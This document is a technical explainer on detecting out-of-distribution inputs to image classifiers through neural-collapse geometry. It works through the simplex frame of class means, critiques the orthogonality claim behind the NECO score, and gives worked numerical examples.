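# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their alignment with the simplex frame of class means

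## The detection task and the geometry of class means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. Inputs from the training classes are in-distribution (ID). For example, an image classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog" must label an image of an airplane as one or the other, and an OOD detector should flag the image before anyone relies on the label. The task concerns only new classes, so a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID because "dog" is one of the training classes.

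Late in training, a classifier's internal representations of its training images tend to gather around one point per class, and those points spread out in equally spaced directions, forming a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex frame. One group of detectors measures how well a new input fits this frame and treats a poor fit as a sign of an unknown class.

### Why classifiers give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

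All the layers of a classifier except the last turn an image into a list of d numbers, the feature vector h. The last layer holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each of the C classes, and computes one class score, or logit, per class:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

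Those probabilities add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 94%, and so do logits of 1, −2 and −3. MaxLogit, a common detection score, is the largest logit, which is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. It therefore keeps the overall level that softmax discards.

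The exponential in the softmax grows so fast that even modest gaps between logits can produce near-certain predictions. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that explains some of this. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values by zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region and never leaves it. Each logit then changes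 at a constant rate, the lead of the fastest-growing one increases without limit, and its softmax probability approaches one. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes have identical rates within a region. However, it also requires unbounded inputs, and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs.

For photographs, the better explanation is the training objective. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs does not need to represent whatever distinguishes airplanes from both. If an airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the network will label it with confidence. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with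 the cats', and a detector based on distance from the class clusters did barely better than chance.

This failure limits every method that works from h, including geometric ones, because no score can recover a difference that the feature vector lacks. To estimate the limit, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, which real detectors don't have. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder test sets from ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The estimate is approximate, since a curved boundary might do somewhat better than a linear one.

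### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A post-hoc detector leaves a trained classifier unchanged and adds a score s(x) for each input x and a threshold τ. The detector accepts x as in-distribution (ID) if s(x) ≥ τ and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise, following the convention in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023). According to *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023), this approach preserves the classifier's accuracy, adds no computation to training, and lets an operator add the detector to a system already in use.

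Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

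Suppose that twenty ID images score 2, 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 23, and that five OOD images score 1, 3, 4, 8.5 and 10.5. A threshold of 5 accepts 95% of the ID images, nineteen out of twenty. Two of the five OOD images also pass it, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. All twenty ID images score above the OOD image at 1, nineteen score above each of those at 3 and 4, fifteen above the one at 8.5 and thirteen above the one at 10.5. That is 86 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 0.86.

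If the score of a single ID image drops from 5 to 3.5, the threshold must drop too, and the detector accepts a third OOD image. FPR95 rises to 60%, while AUROC falls only to 0.85. FPR95 depends on the few lowest-scoring ID images, so the ranking of two detectors can easily change with the metric used.

Both measures depend only on ranking, so a badly overconfident classifier can still support a usable detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier gave the noise images 91% confidence, but real digits tended to get even higher values, so confidence still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. Separation is weaker on harder data, and across 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores based on logits, including MaxLogit.

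Papers differ in which group they call positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark of many detectors, counts ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the original example, the detector would have to flag all five OOD images to catch at least 95% of them. It would also flag seven of the twenty ID images, so FPR95 would be 35% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

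Results also depend on how much the test images differ from the training images. Near-OOD test sets contain classes that closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD sets contain clearly different ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are also object photographs, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

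ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a division of that kind, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Scores on ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore lower partly by definition. Papers also disagree about which sets count as near-OOD, so a near-OOD average means little unless its test sets are named. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, lists the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist and the web photographs of OpenImage-O as near-OOD, whereas Zhang and colleagues class both as far-OOD.

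### Neural collapse

The class mean μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average over all classes. Centring a vector means subtracting μ_G from it. The geometric detectors use the arrangement of the centred class means, m_c = μ_c − μ_G.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described what happens to these vectors when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training images. Across three network architectures and seven datasets they measured four linked tendencies, which they named neural collapse:

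- NC1, variability collapse. The within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training images, tends to zero. All images of a class end up at nearly the same point.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex frame. The lengths become equal, ‖m_c‖ − ‖m_k‖ → 0, and so do the angles, cos(m_c, m_k) → −1/(C − 1) for every pair of different classes c and k.
- NC3, self-duality. Each weight vector lines up with its class mean: w_c/‖w_c‖ − m_c/‖m_c‖ → 0.
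- NC4, nearest class mean. The class with the largest logit w_c · h + b_c becomes the class whose mean μ_c is closest to h.

The odd-looking cosine in NC2 follows from three facts: the centred means have equal lengths, they have equal angles, and they add up to zero because centring removed their average. Write L for the common length and q for the common cosine. The squared length of the sum is then

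0 = ‖m_1 + m_2 + … + m_C‖² = C L² + C(C − 1) L² q

where C L² comes from each vector's product with itself and the rest from the C(C − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. Dividing by C L² leaves 1 + (C − 1)q = 0, so q = −1/(C − 1).

The simplex frame spreads the class means as far apart as possible, which *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) proves with nearly the same sum. The squared length of the sum of any C unit vectors cannot be negative, so the largest cosine between any two of them is at least −1/(C − 1), and only the simplex frame attains that value. The angle between class means is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three, about 96 for ten and 90.06 for a thousand. With many classes, therefore, the feature vector of an ordinary ID image is almost perpendicular to every class mean except its own.

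### How many dimensions the frame needs

The C centred means add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. In a simplex frame they span exactly C − 1. To see this, suppose that a_1 m_1 + … + a_C m_C = 0. Taking the inner product with m_k and inserting the known cosines gives a_k = (a_1 + … + a_C)/C for every k. The coefficients are therefore all equal, which means that the zero sum is the only linear dependence among the means, up to scaling. A simplex frame therefore needs a feature space with at least C − 1 dimensions.

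*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) shows the limit with a digit classifier restricted to two-dimensional features. When the network was trained on three digits, its features approached the frame. No frame exists for ten classes in two dimensions, and when the network was trained on all ten digits, its features were spaced evenly around a circle. Face recognition has the same limit in practice because one dataset has more than 85,000 classes, while the features typically have 512 dimensions.

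Most image classifiers have more feature dimensions than their class means span. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives 512 for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for ImageNet as typical feature dimensions of ResNets, a standard family of image networks. The class-mean subspace, which is the space spanned by the centred means, has 9 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. That leaves 503 dimensions for CIFAR-10 (98% of the total) and 1,049 for ImageNet (51%) in which an unfamiliar input could differ from every class at once.

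### Why centring matters

ReLU networks commonly output features with no negative entries. Two such vectors cannot have a negative inner product, but the simplex frame requires negative cosines, so the raw class means cannot form one. Suppose three class means are 120 degrees apart after centring, each of length 1 in the plane of the first two coordinates, and the global mean is (2, 2, 2). The raw means of the first two classes are then (3, 2, 2) and (1.5, 2.87, 2), which are only about 25 degrees apart. If a detector measured angles from the origin instead of from the global mean, all three class means would lie within a narrow cone.

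The last layer's biases can centre the features. Zhu and colleagues write the logits as w_c · (h − μ_G) + (w_c · μ_G + b_c) and note that the second term goes to zero under collapse. The logits then depend only on the centred feature. NC4 follows if the weight vectors also have equal length, because when the class means are equally far from μ_G, the one nearest to h has the largest inner product with h − μ_G.

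### How closely real networks approach the frame

All of this describes a limit, and in finite training the usual measures of collapse level off at small values above zero, according to Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*. They also report that whether the frame forms at all depends on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Zhu and colleagues had concluded from a simplified model, and from tests with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, that the choice of optimizer made no difference.

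Zhao and colleagues ran about 3,900 trainings and found an exception in AdamW, a popular variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of through the gradient. In one comparison on small clothing images, the NC1 measure fell by more than 97% from its starting value under both Adam and AdamW, so AdamW still produced tight clusters. But the NC2 measure fell by 64% under Adam and only 32% under AdamW, so AdamW's frame was poor. Its class weights also did not sum to zero, which they would have to do to align with class means that sum to zero. The networks and datasets were small, so the size of the effect in large models is an open question.

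Neural collapse describes the features of training images, but a detector also has to handle new ones. In AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers said they also saw collapse on test data, "but at a much slower rate". *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that test images failed to collapse for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ID test features scatter around their class means, and a detector has to distinguish that scatter from the misalignment of features from an unknown class.

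### An example with three classes

A three-dimensional feature space is enough to show the kinds of misfit. Let the global mean be zero, so that centring changes nothing, and let the class means be

m1 = (1, 0, 0), m2 = (−1/2, 0.866, 0), m3 = (−1/2, −0.866, 0)

They have length 1, stand 120 degrees apart and sum to zero, so they form a simplex frame. They span the plane of the first two coordinates, and the third coordinate is the free space. The weight vectors equal the class means and the biases are zero. Four test features depart from the frame in different ways:

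- a = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) lies near class 1, slightly short of the class mean and slightly above the plane. An ordinary ID test image might look like this.
- b = (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) is exactly as long as a, but it lies mostly outside the plane. The weights are zero in the third coordinate, so the logits register only the small part that remains in the plane.
- c = (0.25, 0.433, 0) lies entirely in the plane, midway between classes 1 and 2. It is the average of m1 and m2, and it points directly away from class 3.
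- d = (0.05, 0, 0) lies in the plane and points exactly along class 1, at a twentieth of the length of the class mean.

Geometry alone does not determine which of these are OOD. The vector c could come from an unknown class or from an ID photograph that shows objects of two known classes. This ambiguity arises in practice: when Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit more than one label with OOD images, scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

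A geometric score can measure either how much of the vector lies in the class-mean subspace or how closely the vector points along a single class direction. The first measure makes b look unfamiliar, but not a, c or d. Ben Ammar and colleagues based NECO on this measure and on the claim that OOD data become orthogonal to the class means as training proceeds. Liu and Qin based pScore on the second measure, which makes both b and c look unfamiliar, but d still looks like a perfect member of class 1 despite its tiny length.

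## The claim that unfamiliar inputs are orthogonal to the class means

Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed the orthogonality claim behind NECO as a fifth property of neural collapse and named it ID/OOD orthogonality, or NC5. In words, the claim is about OOD data in general, but their formula is narrower. It uses one vector for a whole OOD dataset, the mean feature μ_OOD, whose cosine with every class mean should tend to zero:

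cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) = μ_c · μ_OOD / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖) → 0 for every class c

To follow this during training they average the size of the cosine over the classes:

OrthoDev = (1/C) × (|cos(μ_1, μ_OOD)| + … + |cos(μ_C, μ_OOD)|)

The absolute values keep positive and negative cosines from cancelling, so OrthoDev is zero only if μ_OOD is orthogonal to all the class means. In the three-class example, a dataset with mean b = (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) has cosines of 0.22, −0.01 and −0.20 with the three class means, and an OrthoDev of 0.14. A dataset with mean a = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) has an OrthoDev of 0.65.

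### The experiments

Ben Ammar and colleagues trained two kinds of network, ResNet-18 and ViT-B, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They trained the ResNet-18 for 350 epochs, or passes through the training images. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They started it from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large photograph collection, and trained it for another 6,000 steps of 128 images each. For each ID dataset, the OOD data were the other CIFAR set and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They saved the networks at regular intervals and computed OrthoDev for each saved copy.

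OrthoDev settled at a low value in every combination, and at a much lower one for the ViT than for the ResNet-18. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that this may explain why NECO works better on the ViT. But the two networks also differ in size, design and pretraining, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Pretraining is a particular problem because ImageNet-21K probably contains many objects of the kinds in CIFAR-100. The network that produces the features would then have been trained on such objects, even though the final classifier was not.

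A ViT trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs reached 72% accuracy, compared with 99% for a pretrained one, yet its final OrthoDev was only slightly higher. OrthoDev can therefore be low in a network that misclassifies more than a quarter of its ID test images.

When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on ImageNet-1K, OrthoDev started at 0.2 for the worst of the OOD datasets and fell only slightly. They attribute the low start to the pretraining. If so, most of the orthogonality was there before fine-tuning began, so these curves are little help in understanding how it develops.

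Two other measurements were meant to show that OOD data form a cluster of their own. The first applies the usual measure of NC1 to OOD data alone, grouped by their own labels:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † denotes the pseudo-inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The measure compares the scatter within classes to the scatter between them. It fell toward zero for ID data, but for OOD data it rose or levelled off at a higher value. Ben Ammar and colleagues take this as evidence that the OOD classes merge into a single cluster around μ_OOD.

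A high ratio is equally consistent with other arrangements. If the images of every OOD class scatter over all the ID classes, some near "cat", some near "truck" and so on, then the means of the OOD classes nearly coincide while the scatter within each class is large. The ratio is then high even though the OOD images form no separate cluster. *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes OOD features as dispersed rather than clustered around their mean.

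The ratio was lowest when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD data was CIFAR-10. Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100 including all the CIFAR-10 labels. In fact, CIFAR-100 has no class for cats, dogs or airplanes, though it does have related classes such as leopards, wolves and pickup trucks. A simpler explanation is that features that separate a hundred kinds of object also separate ten similar ones.

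The other measurement treats the OOD dataset as one extra class and recomputes how far the angles between class means depart from those of a simplex frame. The departure levelled off below 0.10 in all cases, though adding the OOD data raised it when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset. If the means formed an exact frame with the extra class, the vector from the ID global mean μ_G to μ_OOD would be orthogonal to every centred class mean, which would be strong evidence for the claim. This is because the line from the centre of a face of a regular simplex, such as a tetrahedron, to the opposite corner is perpendicular to that face.

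However, the measure averages over all pairs of means, and few of them involve the OOD data. With ten ID classes there are 55 pairs, of which ten include μ_OOD. If the other 45 had no departure, an average departure of 0.10 would mean the OOD cosines were off by 0.55 on average. With a hundred ID classes, only 100 of 5,050 pairs include μ_OOD, so the result hardly depends on where the OOD mean lies. This may be why the OOD data made a visible difference only for CIFAR-10.

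### A dataset's mean and its members

If every OOD feature is orthogonal to the class means, so is their average. The converse is false, and the three-class example gives a simple counterexample. Let an OOD dataset consist of three inputs with the features

(1, 0, 0.1), (−1/2, 0.866, 0.1) and (−1/2, −0.866, 0.1)

Each input points in nearly the same direction as a class mean, with a cosine of 0.995, and is only 6 degrees above the class plane. The average of the inputs is (0, 0, 0.1), which is orthogonal to all three class means. OrthoDev is therefore zero, even though every input looks like a clear member of a known class. If the third coordinate were zero, the inputs would all lie in the plane and their mean would be the zero vector. That vector has an inner product of zero with every class mean but no direction, so OrthoDev would be undefined.

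The same cancellation could easily happen in real data. A varied OOD dataset contains images that resemble different known classes, so their components inside the class-mean subspace point in opposing directions and largely cancel when averaged. Any component outside the subspace that the images share remains in the mean. OrthoDev could therefore fall during training because the OOD images spread more evenly over the known classes, without any of them leaving the subspace.

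The theorem that Ben Ammar and colleagues offer in support of NECO concerns only the score of μ_OOD, and they acknowledge that a score of zero for the mean does not imply a score of zero for each input. They therefore add the hypothesis that OOD data form a cluster orthogonal to the frame, and they cite the NC1 and NC2 measurements and a set of scatter plots.

The plots do show individual inputs, with the features of a ViT trained on CIFAR-10 projected onto the first two principal components of the ID data, the two directions in which those data vary most. The ID classes form separate clusters, and the OOD images gather around the origin. But a frame of ten classes has nine dimensions. When the ten class means are projected onto any plane in that nine-dimensional space, their root-mean-square length is 47% of their true length. An OOD feature near the origin of the plot could still have most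 of its length in the other seven dimensions of the frame.

### The effect of using uncentred means

NC2 describes centred class means, whereas OrthoDev uses the raw ones, and this can change the result completely. One version of the earlier three-class example has a global mean of (2, 2, 2) and a frame in the plane of the first two coordinates. If the OOD mean is (2, 2, 3), subtracting the global mean gives (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to every centred class mean. But the OOD mean's cosines with the raw class means (3, 2, 2), (1.5, 2.87, 2) and (1.5, 1.13, 2) are 0.94, 0.94 and almost 1, which gives an OrthoDev of 0.96.

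An OrthoDev of exactly zero is in one respect a stricter condition than orthogonality to the frame. It requires a vector to be orthogonal to every class mean, and therefore to their average, the global mean. The geometry of the frame gives no reason to expect orthogonality to the global mean.

If the OOD images spread evenly over the known classes, μ_OOD may end up close to μ_G. Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, derives the cosine for a vector at the global mean itself:

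cos(μ_G, μ_c) = ‖μ_G‖ / ‖μ_c‖

When the raw class means are equally long, the formula holds and OrthoDev measures only how far the whole set of features sits from the origin, relative to the length of the class means. A balanced set of new ID images also has its mean near μ_G, so it would get about the same OrthoDev. Ben Ammar and colleagues do not report the OrthoDev of an ID test set, which would be a natural control.

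The choice of reference vectors made a large difference in Wu and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned a network on auxiliary OOD images with a penalty that pushes OOD features to be orthogonal to the classifier's weight vectors. On other OOD data, which the network had not seen, the average cosine was 0.00003 with the predicted class's weight vector but still 0.31 with the class mean. Under collapse, weight vectors line up with the *centred* class means, so the difference probably comes from a component shared by all the raw means.

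Another difficulty is that a ResNet-18's features come out of a ReLU, so its class means and OOD means have no negative entries. The inner product of two such means is zero only if every term in it is zero. Exact NC5 would therefore require every feature unit that responds to any ID class to output zero for the entire OOD dataset.

Even unrelated non-negative vectors have a substantial cosine. If the entries of two long vectors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution with negative values set to zero, their cosine is close to 1/π, or about 0.32. Averaging many such vectors within each dataset removes the random differences, so the cosine between the dataset means approaches one.

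A ViT normalises its features before the last layer, which usually leaves both positive and negative entries, so its means can be orthogonal without using separate units. This alone could give the ViT a lower plateau than the ResNet-18, even if its OOD inputs fit the frame no worse.

### What counts as a low value

When entries of both signs are possible, the opposite problem arises, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Take a fixed unit vector and a random one in D dimensions. The squared coordinates of the random vector add up to one, and each has the same expected value, so the squared cosine between the two vectors averages 1/D. The cosine itself is close to normally distributed around zero, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected absolute cosine is therefore about

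√(2 / (πD))

The chance level for OrthoDev is 0.035 in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18 and 0.029 in the 768 dimensions of ViT-B. An OrthoDev near this level means only that the OOD mean is no closer to the class means than a random direction would be. It doesn't show that training pushed them apart. The value of 0.2 at the start of the ImageNet fine-tuning is about seven times the chance level.

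ViT-B has 768 feature dimensions, fewer than the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, so its class means cannot form a simplex frame. If the means span all 768 dimensions, no nonzero vector is orthogonal to every one of them, and exact NC5 is impossible. At best, the network could spread the means evenly. The average squared cosine between the means and any direction would then be 1/768, which limits OrthoDev to 0.036. The value of 0.2 is far above that limit, so the raw means must be bunched along the direction of μ_OOD. A global mean away from the origin would have this effect.

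Averaging over classes can also hide alignment with a single class. Suppose the global mean is zero, the class means form a perfect frame, and an OOD dataset has its mean exactly on one of them. Its cosine is 1 with that class and −1/(C − 1) with each of the other C − 1 classes. The absolute values add up to 2, so OrthoDev is 2/C. That is 0.2 for ten classes but 0.02 for a hundred, which is below the chance level for a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, an OOD mean that coincided with a class mean could thus score as more orthogonal than a random vector. The largest absolute cosine over the classes would be a better measure than the average, since it would be 1 in this case.

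### The angles of individual inputs

A detector scores one input at a time, so NECO depends on whether individual OOD features are orthogonal to the frame. Wu and colleagues observed that the features of unseen OOD images "almost lie in the same subspace as ID features", which seems to contradict that orthogonality.

The evidence for that remark is one three-dimensional plot. It shows test images from two CIFAR-10 classes together with SVHN images, and its axes are the weight vectors of the two classes and the leading principal component of the OOD features. Judging by the order of the panels, the plot shows a network fine-tuned by outlier exposure, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on auxiliary OOD images. Such training may well change where OOD features lie, so the plot is weak evidence against NC5, which concerns networks trained on ID data alone.

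Wu and colleagues' averages for an ordinarily trained network are more relevant. The cosine between a feature and the weight vector of its predicted class averaged 0.69 for ID inputs and 0.47 for OOD inputs. With class means in place of weight vectors, the averages were 0.94 and 0.81. They also measured a reconstruction error, the part of a feature that no combination of the weight vectors can reproduce. It was 0.19 for ID inputs and 0.32 for OOD inputs. A feature of length one orthogonal to all the weight vectors would have an error of 1. The OOD inputs fit worse on all three measures but were far from orthogonal.

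Abrahao ran the most direct test, using an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the same type of network and ID dataset as in one of the NC5 experiments. For each input, Abrahao computed the largest cosine between its feature and any class mean, and the share of the feature's length that lies in the ID subspace. The table gives the averages and the angle corresponding to each average share.

| Features | Largest cosine with a class mean | Share of length in the ID subspace | Corresponding angle to the subspace |
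|---|---|---|---|
| ID training images | 0.958 | 0.981 | 11° |
| Near-OOD test images | 0.719 | 0.953 | 18° |
| Far-OOD test images | 0.699 | 0.949 | 18° |
| Shuffled features | 0.096 | 0.171 | 80° |

Abrahao made the shuffled features artificially by taking each coordinate from a randomly chosen ID feature, which destroys the relations between coordinates. Their angle of 80 degrees shows that the measurement can detect near-orthogonality. Real OOD images had an angle of about 18 degrees, only 7 degrees more than the ID training images. A detector probably faces an even smaller difference, because the features of new ID images scatter more than those of training images.

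Only a small minority of the near-OOD images can have a share far below the average of 0.953. No share can exceed 1, so fewer than a tenth of the images can have a share of 0.5 or less, which corresponds to an angle of at least 60 degrees.

The OOD images differed more in their direction within the subspace. In a ten-class frame, a vector halfway between two class means has a cosine of 0.67 with each of them. The near-OOD average was slightly higher, at 0.72. A typical OOD image was therefore much more like vector c in the three-class example, which lies in the plane between two classes, than vector b, which rises out of that plane.

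In a second measurement, Abrahao used uncentred features and the subspace spanned by the ten weight vectors. That subspace contained 72% of the squared length of ID features and 65% of the squared length of OOD features. The expected share for a random direction in 512 dimensions is 2%. Abrahao also reimplemented Wu and colleagues' training method, which is designed to push OOD features out of this subspace, and the OOD share dropped to 7%. A ResNet-18 can therefore be trained to make OOD features nearly orthogonal to the subspace, but ordinary training did not produce this result.

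These results do not refute NC5 as a statement about means. In Abrahao's near-OOD data, centred features had an average length of 4.29, with components of about 4.1 inside the ID subspace and 1.24 outside it. If the inside components pointed in many directions and averaged to a vector a tenth as long, while the outside components all pointed the same way, the dataset's mean would be at 72 degrees to the subspace, even though a typical feature was at 18 degrees. Abrahao does not report the mean's angle, so this only illustrates how both findings could be true.

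A weaker claim than orthogonality fits the evidence better. According to *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ID features concentrate their variance in a principal subspace, while OOD features spread more of theirs outside it. Abrahao's figures are consistent with this, with an average length outside the subspace of 0.96 for ID training images, 1.24 for near-OOD images and 1.37 for far-OOD images. ID features also have a component outside the subspace, and *CORE* (2026) reports that it carries information about their class. *BootOOD* (2025), which trains networks to separate ID from OOD inputs by feature length, counts NECO among the methods that rely on "strong angular-separation assumptions".

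It is still unclear whether the claim holds for vision transformers. Their OrthoDev was much lower, and the scatter plots that place OOD images near the origin also come from a ViT. Those plots are more informative for a ViT than they would be for a ResNet because, as Abrahao notes, a ViT's normalisation step gives all features roughly the same length. An OOD feature near the origin of the plot must therefore have most of its length in directions the plot doesn't show, which could be outside the frame or among the frame's seven remaining dimensions. Measuring the share of each feature's length that lies within all nine dimensions would distinguish these possibilities.

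A detector can work even when the angles of OOD inputs aren't close to 90°, because AUROC depends only on whether OOD inputs tend to have larger angles than ID inputs. In *EPA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the angle between each feature and the ID subspace as a score by itself. Its AUROC averaged 0.91 across three ImageNet networks and four OOD datasets, ranging from 0.87 on ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to fool classifiers, to 0.96 on textures.

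## NECO: the share of a feature vector inside the class-mean subspace

NECO scores an input by the cosine of the angle between its feature vector and a subspace that holds most of the variation in the ID training features. A vector inside the subspace scores 1, and a vector orthogonal to it scores 0. Ben Ammar and colleagues often multiply this cosine by MaxLogit, so "NECO" can refer to two scores that can behave quite differently. Below, "the ratio" means the cosine alone, and "the product" means the cosine times MaxLogit.

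### The algorithm

Let D be the number of entries in a feature vector h, and d the number of principal components that the detector keeps. The preparation happens once for each trained classifier:

1. Run the training images through the network and collect their feature vectors.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these vectors, which gives the principal components at right angles to one another and in order of decreasing variance.
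3. Keep the first d directions and stack them as the rows of a matrix P.
4. Choose a threshold τ, for example the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed.

The detector then treats each new input as follows:

5. Compute the feature vector h and the logits.
6. Project h onto the d directions, which gives the d numbers in Ph.
7. Divide the length of the projection by the full length: ratio = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.
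8. Multiply by the largest logit, if the score includes MaxLogit, and accept the input as ID if the result is at least τ.

The projection takes d × D multiplications. For a ViT-B with D = 768 feature dimensions and d = 270, that is about a quarter of the multiplications the last layer needs to produce 1,000 logits.

PCA makes no use of class labels, yet in a fully collapsed network it recovers the class-mean subspace. The covariance of the training features is the sum of the within-class part Σ_W, which NC1 sends to zero, and the between-class part Σ_B. If all classes have the same number of images and the centred means have length L, then

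Σ_B = (m_1 m_1ᵀ + … + m_C m_Cᵀ) / C

This matrix has the value L²/(C − 1) in every direction inside the class-mean subspace and zero in every direction orthogonal to it. ("Tight" in "equiangular tight frame" refers to these equal values.) The first C − 1 principal components therefore span exactly the class-mean subspace.

The equal values also mean that PCA does not favor any direction inside the frame. If d is smaller than C − 1, small irregularities in the data determine which directions PCA keeps, and the ratio may fall more for some classes than for others. In the three-class example, keeping only the first coordinate would leave m1 with a ratio of 1 but reduce m2 and m3 to 0.5, although all three are perfect class means.

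### The four example vectors

In that example the class-mean subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, so d = 2 and P simply drops the third coordinate. For a = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2),

ratio = √(0.9² + 0.1²) / √(0.9² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.906 / 0.927 = 0.98

The other values follow in the same way.

| Vector | Ratio | MaxLogit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, near class 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
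| b, mostly outside the plane | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| c, midway between classes 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| d, very short | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The ratio detects b, whose features leave the subspace, but it gives c and d a perfect score. That is higher than the score of the ordinary ID image a, so any threshold that accepts a also accepts c and d. The ratio misses every OOD input whose features stay inside the subspace, whatever their direction or length. This is a serious weakness if typical OOD images resemble c more than b, as they did in Abrahao's measurements on a ResNet-18.

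The product separates a from the other three vectors, but in this example MaxLogit alone does too. The ratio becomes useful when a feature has large logits and also a large component that doesn't affect them. For example, raising the third coordinate of a from 0.2 to 2 leaves all the logits unchanged, so MaxLogit stays at 0.90, but the ratio falls to 0.41 and the product to 0.37.

### What centring and standardising change

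The published formula applies P to h without subtracting the global mean μ_G, and the pseudocode includes no centring or standardising step. Subtracting μ_G from h before measuring either length would be more natural, because the frame is centred on the global mean. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also leaves h uncentred when restating the score, and treats the MaxLogit factor as optional.

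The pseudocode allows another reading because it passes the features to a fitted PCA object, which in common software libraries subtracts the training mean before projecting. The numerator would then use the centred feature and the denominator the raw one.

The centred and uncentred ratios can differ greatly. Suppose the global mean of the three-class example moves from zero to (2, 2, 2), and all four test vectors move with it. The centred ratio doesn't change, but the uncentred ratio becomes 0.85 for a, 0.72 for b, 0.86 for c and 0.82 for d. Much of each vector now consists of the shared offset, which hides the difference between a and b.

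The mixed version gives 0.22 for a, 0.05 for b, 0.13 for c and 0.01 for d, and these values no longer measure an angle. Because the raw lengths in the denominator are all similar, the score mostly reflects how far the projected feature lies from the global mean, so it ranks c and d well below a. Such an implementation could catch inputs that NECO should miss, according to the geometric argument for it.

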